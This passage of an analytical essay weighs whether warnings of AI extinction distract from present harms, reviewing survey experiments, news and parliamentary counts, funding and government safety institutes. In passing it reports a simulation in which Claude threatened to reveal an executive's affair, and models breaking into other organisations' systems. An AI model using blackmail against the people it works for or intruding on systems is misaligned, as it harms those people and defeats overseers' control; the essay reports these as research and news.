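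The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios reported that month that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. The warnings are at most part of the reason for the inquiry, because the models had actually broken into other organisations' systems. Even so, a company that tells investors its product may be catastrophic and tells customers it is safe needs to be able to reconcile the two claims.

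Anthropic's most expensive dispute is over military use of its models, not extinction risk. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could deter other customers.

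The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business over how people use its models, though it is not evidence about extinction. The publicity may also have brought the company other business, since Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States soon after the dispute became public.

Warnings of extinction also seem to encourage demands for much stricter rules than the companies have asked for. City AM reported that after Coxon's resignation, the British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on the development of superintelligence. Lotz describes growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. A treaty could prevent the companies from building the product their valuations depend on, and Amodei still says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

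In 2025 half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. Serazio, citing a Pew survey from June 2026, calls the technology "deeply unpopular". Anthropic lists local opposition to data centres among the risks to its business. But people have many other reasons to dislike AI, including electricity bills, lost jobs and fake videos, so we can't infer from its unpopularity how much the extinction warnings have harmed the companies.

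## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to readers

A poll can't separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effect of electricity bills or fake videos, but an experiment can. If researchers choose at random who reads a warning, the readers should otherwise resemble the non-readers, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance comes from the warning. If the distraction claim is right, readers should become less concerned about present harms. If Vinsel's original complaint is right, and critics do spread the promoters' inflated claims, readers should come away with an exaggerated idea of AI.

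### Three experiments on headlines

The largest test of the distraction claim is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants altogether:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
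- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each study had four groups. Three of them read five headlines, each with a few lines of text underneath. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. They also preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions in advance so that they couldn't choose them later to fit the results.

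Study 1 asked participants how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they later realized that it combined different judgments, since someone can think AI could do something terrible and still expect that it won't. Study 2 therefore asked about likelihood (whether the problem would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

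The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
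| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously, but anyone who runs many tests will get some values that low by luck. Study 2 had 27 hypotheses. If none of the effects it looked for existed, and the tests were independent of one another, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

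1 − 0.95^27 = 0.75

Adjusted P values are higher than the original ones to allow for the number of tests. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every P value by that number. Hoes and Gilardi don't name their method, but it must be less strict, because it raised one value from 0.02 to 0.22 and another only from 0.27 to 0.56.

The warnings made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The change was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 per cent of the range. On a ten-point scale, the change was proportionally about half as large and was no longer significant after adjustment.

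The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, which is not reason enough to dismiss it. But more people answered the same question in Study 3, and the perceived impact rose slightly. The original P value of 0.45 for that rise implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. This leaves room for a slight distraction effect but rules out one as large as in Study 2, at least among Americans answering the questions in Study 3. The results may have differed because half the participants in Study 2 were British, or because participants in Study 2 each rated one statement of each kind while those in Study 3 rated them all.

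Across the groups, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, because an event that threatens human survival would have a greater impact than biased software. Perhaps participants had something milder in mind, or couldn't take the premise seriously. Either way, the impact ratings are unreliable, and they are the only sign of distraction.

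A more general problem is that people can rate bias and extinction equally high without having to choose between them, as they would when deciding how to spend limited time on campaigning. The studies also included rankings, which do force a choice, and a petition for responsible AI development that participants could sign. Results for these would be a better test of distraction, but the article doesn't report them separately. The control group had probably seen extinction warnings already, since the 2023 statement had been in the news for months before Study 1 began, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more headlines.

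Hoes was careful about the result when it came out. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The article's title omits that qualifier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that defends the people who worry about extinction, goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted. It fairly points out that Hoes was unlikely to be biased toward those who issue the warnings, since she had announced the paper with a remark about "sci-fi doom".

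The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They can't show how a newspaper or a parliament divides its time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this gap in its review of the research.

### Does a warning inflate the technology?

In Study 1, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing both existential and immediate harm. This result counts against the charge that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms, but a critic could call it criti-hype, arguing that a frightening story led readers to see AI as powerful in general. The increase for immediate harm was weaker in Study 3 and wasn't significant after adjustment.

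Study 2 also measured the "perceived power of AI", which bears more directly on the criti-hype charge. Hoes and Gilardi list this and feelings towards AI among their outcomes, but the article gives no result for either. Their data are public, so other researchers can check whether the warnings made AI seem more powerful. That result would be useful because the capability effects the article reports all concern harm, and a person can think AI is good at causing damage without thinking it is good at anything a customer would pay for. The studies also asked about AI's capability to bring benefits, so the data could show whether the warnings changed those answers too.

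Warnings inflate AI only if they make readers' beliefs about it less accurate, so even a clear rise in perceived power wouldn't establish inflation. Suppose a warning moves a reader's answer to a question about AI's abilities from 3 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. The reader's error shrinks from 1 to 0.72 if the right answer is 4, but grows from 1 to 1.28 if the right answer is 2. The experiment would record the same change of 0.28 in both cases.

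Nobody knows whether AI could cause extinction, so researchers can't score the Zurich results for accuracy. They could score people's estimates of abilities that have been tested, such as how often a current model completes the British institute's simulated attack on a company network. Todd found that the public has mostly underestimated AI progress, so a warning that raised these estimates might well make them more accurate, though it could still mislead people about the chance of extinction.

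*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* is a forum post about an experiment with vivid stories. One commenter argued that raising concern is a good goal only if people come to understand something true.

### Human-like language and "doomsday" articles

LaCroix and colleagues blame some of the exaggeration on vocabulary, because lay readers take words like "reasoning" in their everyday sense. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change what people think of AI. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and gave each seven or eight pages of articles, with questions before and after. They had 815 participants after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

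The articles covered either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The articles on each topic came in two versions. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether people expected AI to replace human workers and whom they blamed when AI caused harm. They compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and counted anything above 3 as moderate evidence. When they combined the results for both technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording has no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on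 the other. This weakens the idea that a few human-like verbs are enough to mislead people. It is weaker evidence against LaCroix and colleagues, who describe a habit that goes back decades, because the effect of years of such language might not show up after 40 minutes.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. These readers' opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both measures rose slightly among people who read the neutral articles, so the falls weren't just a result of answering a survey twice.

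If Serazio is right that talk of extinction makes AI sound useful at work, the Doomsday readers should also have become more confident that AI can do people's jobs. Hou and colleagues combined six questions about AI replacing doctors, teachers, experts and human company into one score. The average was 0.20 both before and after the reading, with a Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no change.

This is some of the most direct evidence against the sales argument, but the combined score mixes questions about what AI will be able to do with questions about what people want. The separate answers moved in different directions:

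- The share who expected AI to replace human experts rose by nine percentage points.
- The share who would prefer an AI system to a human doctor fell by six points.
- The share who would want AI to do most of the teaching of children fell by four points.

The group was too small for any of these changes to be conclusive. If a larger study confirmed them, the warnings would be making AI look both more powerful and less attractive, and a combined score would not show this. Whether that helps a company depends on whether its customers buy AI because it seems powerful or because they like it.

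The result on loss of control is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used more extreme statements after the reading than before it. One of the earlier statements was that people may rely too much on AI, while one of the later ones was that they may be unable to turn it off. As you would expect, agreement fell in every group, but it fell by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers, compared with about 0.35 among people who had read the neutral articles on language models. The warnings may therefore have increased the fear of losing control, although Hou and colleagues report no test of that comparison.

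They also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and found more human-like language in the Doomsday group's descriptions after the reading. They call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive on their own scale.

### Extinction as a reason to act

A warning can change what people believe without making them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

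Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This prevents people from calling everything important, which is the weakness of the ratings in the Zurich experiments. Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Extinction had the lowest average score, but it was second-worst in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the results when it calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics".

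Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. The study also used only three messages per theme, so one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Better-written messages about extinction might have been more effective.

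The authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on public issues. They accept that AI could cause extinction, but they think that talking about it is a poor way to get anything done. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce the risk of extinction.

Both sides can use that finding. A subject that motivates people so little seems unlikely to distract them from concerns about jobs and children. But if extinction is the theme least likely to make voters contact their representatives, a company that wanted to avoid regulation might be happy for everyone to discuss it, which would fit Kayser-Bril's account of the warnings as a defence against regulation. The test measured only motivation, so it can't show whether the messages made AI seem more powerful.

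### The Harvard event

Much longer exposure to the argument may have a larger effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

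The rise in the median makes the change sound larger than it was, because people chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer at all. Those who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

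This is much weaker evidence than the Zurich experiments because there was no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Only 89 of about 180 audience members completed both surveys, and all of them had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world. Soares and Kestin, who were on stage, also wrote the paper. But the result is a reason not to assume that a long argument has as little effect as a headline or the five-minute readings in Field's survey.

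### An experiment on buyers and investors

Nearly all these results come from people who answered questions minutes after reading something. The effects could disappear within a day, or build up over years of similar headlines. The Zurich and human-like language experiments both recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its users aren't typical of the public. More importantly for the charge, none of the studies set out to recruit investors, newspaper editors or legislators. The interest claim is mostly about what those people do, and a member of the public who finds AI frightening may have no money to invest in Anthropic.

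A direct test of the sales claim would recruit professional investors and people who buy software for companies. Each would read one of four announcements from an invented AI company:

| | No mention of extinction | Warning of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Modest account of the product's abilities | A | B |
| Impressive account of the product's abilities | C | D |

Investors would then divide $100 between the company, a rival and a safe bond. Software buyers would state the most they would pay for a licence. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers could use a real company and rival, and pay some participants based on how their investments did over the following year.

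If the letters stand for the average amount that each group invests in the company, the effect of the warning is

((B − A) + (D − C)) / 2

The design also tests how the warning works. If the warning sells AI by making it sound powerful, it should help most when investors have little other evidence of the product's power, so B − A should be larger than D − C. If the two differences are about equal, the warning must work some other way, such as by making the company look honest.

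Such an experiment would need a lot of investors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold, researchers need roughly this many people with the warning and the same number without it:

n = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. With 400 investors, half of whom read a warning, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect would be a d of 0.28, or $7 out of the $100 if the standard deviation were $25. An effect of $2.50 would matter a great deal to a company trying to raise billions, but detecting it would take more than 3,000 investors.

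The researchers should also vary who gives the warning. If a professor's warning raised AI share prices as much as a chief executive's, the warnings would help the companies whatever the speaker's motive. Zhang (2026) has published data from a similar experiment, *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, in which 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists and AI companies. It measured trust and fear rather than investment.

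Participants should answer factual questions about what current AI can do, so that researchers can tell whether a warning that attracted money did so by misleading people. A second survey a month later would show whether the effect lasted. Even then, the experiment would not measure the free publicity a company might get from a warning, because every participant would read about the company with or without the warning.

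Where the money came from would matter as much as the total. If investors moved money from the rival to the company that gave the warning, they were probably rewarding a reputation for caution. If they moved money from the bond into both AI companies, that would look much more like hype.

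## Counts of attention, money and laws

Institutions that deal with bias and lost jobs could turn to something else even if readers keep caring about those harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. If extinction becomes a "global priority", other subjects lose time and money. Rules for one danger can also get in the way of rules for another. For example, limiting the open release of models might make a rogue AI less likely, but it would also make models harder to inspect and could protect monopolies.

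Richards and colleagues, one of whom is a vice president at Google, say that a new priority "necessarily implies" less attention for present harms. That claim is too strong, because the attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI. For example, a minister who opens an AI office after reading about extinction may spend less time on fisheries and just as much on facial recognition.

Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments with Emma Hoes found little sign of distraction among readers, but he still takes the danger to institutions seriously. According to the Hertie School, he and four co-authors warned in 2024 that dominant stories about generative AI can skew policy agendas and research priorities. They called for independent research, which here means counting attention, money and laws.

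### An early count

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald made one of the first attempts to test claims about distraction. He worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, but he complained that both sides made these claims without looking at any evidence. He examined policy, internet searches, social media followers and grants.

On policy, he pointed to President Biden's executive order, which included measures on present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference, privacy and workers' rights. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and Congress passed almost no AI legislation that year.

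Britain's AI Safety Summit in November was better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said national governments and other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

For searches, Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards on 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several well-known critics. Interest in 11 of them was higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. He then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. For ten topics, the effect could have been zero. The other four were:

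- Emily Bender, up 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in extinction
- the Algorithmic Justice League, up 0.3
- "AI ethics", down 0.1
- copyright, down 0.3

The two increases were for a critic and a campaigning organisation, while the two decreases were for subjects. This may be chance, or the warnings may have made their opponents better known without interesting people in the subjects those opponents wanted to discuss. The same problem affects his count of Twitter followers. Critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before, and three of them, including Bender, gained many suddenly, but some of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction.

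The grants were also increasing. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the 2023 statement.

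Grunewald found some reason to think the warnings had not yet drawn attention or money away from present harms, though he called each piece of evidence weak on its own. He had also come to think the argument about distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to disagree about. That is probably true of individuals, but a legislature has to set its timetable before everyone agrees.

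### More attention, but less than there might have been

Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the warnings, yet Grunewald's model estimated that the warnings had reduced them. Both can be true if searches would have risen even more without the warnings.

Suppose, for example, that a parliament held 20 hearings on AI in the year before the warnings and 100 in the year after. Nobody can observe what it would have done in the second year without the warnings, so the table includes two guesses. Both assume that the share of hearings on present harms would have stayed at 60 per cent.

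| | Hearings on AI | On present harms | Share on present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the warnings | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Year after the warnings | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Second year without warnings, guess A | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Second year without warnings, guess B | 40 | 24 | 60% |

A defender of the warnings can say that hearings on present harms rose from 12 to 30. A critic can reply that their share fell by half. Neither figure measures the effect of the warnings, which is the number of hearings on present harms that took place minus the number that would have taken place otherwise:

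Guess A: 30 − 36 = −6

Guess B: 30 − 24 = +6

If guess A is right, ChatGPT would have caused many of the extra hearings anyway, and present harms got six fewer hearings because of the warnings. If guess B is right, the warnings raised parliament's interest in AI so much that present harms got six more hearings, even though their share fell.

Grunewald used a model to estimate how many searches other AI topics would have received without the interest in extinction. The estimate holds only if nothing besides general interest in AI affected both interest in extinction and interest in the other topics. He admitted that this assumption was unrealistic. Most later counts include no such estimate, so they can show how much attention present harms received but not how much they lost.

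### Newspapers

The warnings got into the news. A researcher at the University of Nottingham searched a news database in June 2023 and found more than 2,000 articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". Another count, described in The Conversation, covered articles in three American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". The Independent reports that 2023 was the first year in which more of these articles touched on AI than on nuclear weapons. This suggests that AI had become a more popular doomsday scenario, but a search for those two words would miss most articles about biased hiring software.

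Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, give a better idea of the proportions. They collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 16,312 articles that mentioned some harm from AI. An article could count under several headings:

| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
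| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias got nearly twice as many articles as existential risk, so extinction did not dominate the coverage. But existential risk got almost four times as many as environmental harm. Critics who care mainly about energy and water therefore have more reason to complain than those who care about jobs.

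The percentages are rough. A language model sorted the articles, and in a test sample it put about 15 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. The figures are also totals for almost three years, so they can't show whether coverage of bias fell when the warnings arrived.

The choice of categories also affects the counts. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries, drawn from the same database and period. In the United States, 20.0 per cent of the articles dealt with "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" and 20.2 per cent with discrimination and toxic content. The first category also includes ordinary failures, so the similar shares do not necessarily mean that talk of dangerous AI had caught up with talk of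 bias.

In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 opinion articles about AI that had appeared in Swedish newspapers by October 2023. Short-term risks were central to 31 of them, and long-term or existential risks to 11. The other 32 were not mainly about risk. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risks increased more than those on long-term ones. Politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none of the 11 articles on long-term or existential risks.

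The sample is small, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles. The researchers were hardly biased towards the warnings, since one of them had co-written an article in the sample whose title says that scare stories about AI hide the real problems. Other members of the team classified that article.

Some coverage is hard to put in either group. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT appeared, journalists wrote more about danger and more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying what they were. Such vague references could help either side, because a reader may take them to mean a robot uprising or a faulty benefits system.

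### Summits and parliaments

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the dangers diplomats discuss. They reviewed 167 papers and found 14 kinds of risk and harm, including discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers. They argue that the British summit and a parallel G7 process prioritized speculative catastrophes instead.

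The review counted papers but not the contents of policy documents, so it measured only one side of the gap it describes. The round tables at the British summit suggest that its description was right for that event. The review also shows that research on present harms was flourishing, with a substantial number of papers on bias. The gap is therefore between academics and diplomats, and doesn't show that researchers had been distracted.

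National parliaments look different. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent. Within those speeches, the share that dealt with work, including jobs, skills and surveillance by employers, rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. As a share of all speeches, then, debate about AI and work tripled:

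2023: 1.06% × 0.180 = 0.19%

2026: 1.70% × 0.338 = 0.57%

Members' discussion of other AI topics also grew, from 0.87 to 1.13 per cent of all speeches, although its share of the AI debate fell from 82 to 66 per cent.

Parliamentary debate about AI and work grew fast in the three years after the 2023 statement, which would be surprising if extinction warnings had seriously distracted parliaments from jobs. But Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, and attention to bias or police surveillance could have fallen even as debate about work grew. Their data also start in 2023, too late to show clearly what parliaments debated before the warnings.

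Speeches about AI and work aren't necessarily about harm, either. Of the policy responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2 per cent were ways to encourage AI or invest in it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2.3 per cent. Harm may be competing for legislators' attention mainly with the hope that AI will make their country rich.

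That is also a problem for Kayser-Bril's account of the European Union. He notes that official lists of AI risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, left out the collapse of society. Ursula von der Leyen echoed the 2023 statement in a September 2023 speech, in which she also praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

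The EU adopted the act in 2024, after her speech, with its duties for high-risk uses intact. The Commission proposed delaying those duties in November 2025, citing simpler rules and competitiveness. This order of events is consistent with a successful distraction. But while fear of extinction may have made voluntary rules look more respectable in 2023, it poorly explains a decision two years later to ease the rules for business.

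### Money and staff

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, makes the fullest case about money and influence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI may pose long-term risks but think that superintelligence gets "outsized" attention. They blame a common practice in effective altruism of setting priorities by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive today. Donors who reason like this will always rank extinction above bias, however well documented the bias is.

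This is a good criticism of some donors. It applies less well to people who think AI could kill everyone within a decade, since they could make preventing extinction their priority even if they counted only the eight billion people now alive.

For evidence, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had given to AI safety research. That figure, from a 2023 overview, is far more than the Algorithmic Justice League received, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's other main interests included malaria and farm animals, so without the extinction warnings, much of the money might have gone to those causes. Funders also continue to support work on present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five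 years to Humanity AI, a programme that aims to make AI serve people and communities. To show displacement, critics would need to find funders who had moved money from work on present harms to catastrophic risk.

Loi and colleagues also describe how influence can work through staff. In 2022 a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI and organised "Insight Forums" in 2023. Civil rights groups with smaller budgets would find this route to influence hard to match.

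The forums' subjects suggest that it had limited effect on the agenda. One of the nine was about "doomsday scenarios", while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. When the senators published their plan in May 2024, its most prominent proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. The plan disappointed civil rights groups, but it was mainly innovation that had taken priority over their concerns.

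### The safety institutes

The clearest case of an official body dropping work on bias is Britain's AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023 and said it would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of human control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

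Critics have a strong example in an institute that grew out of the alarm about AI in 2023 and later dropped its work on bias but continued its work on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research into keeping AI systems under control. Loi and colleagues list the fund among the signs of misplaced priorities.

Yet the change in politics explains the timing of the cuts better than the warnings do. The warnings had been prominent for almost two years by then, but the Labour government, which wanted growth, and the American administration, which was hostile to much of this work, were new. Three days before Kyle's announcement, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The warnings probably did help decide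 which work survived, though the new remit also covered fraud and child abuse, which are present harms.

Britain might never have had such an institute without the warnings. If so, the warnings didn't divert it from work on bias. They could still have reduced work on bias elsewhere, if the institute's staff and money would otherwise have gone to a privacy or employment regulator, but nobody seems to have investigated whether they would have.

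The change of government explains nearly all of the shift in US AI policy. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included testing models for cybersecurity risks and for their potential to help people make biological and chemical weapons.

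Work on present harms also lost government support well beyond the institute. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on diversity and misinformation, eventually hundreds of them. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. Extinction warnings are unlikely to have caused these changes, because David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering three months later.
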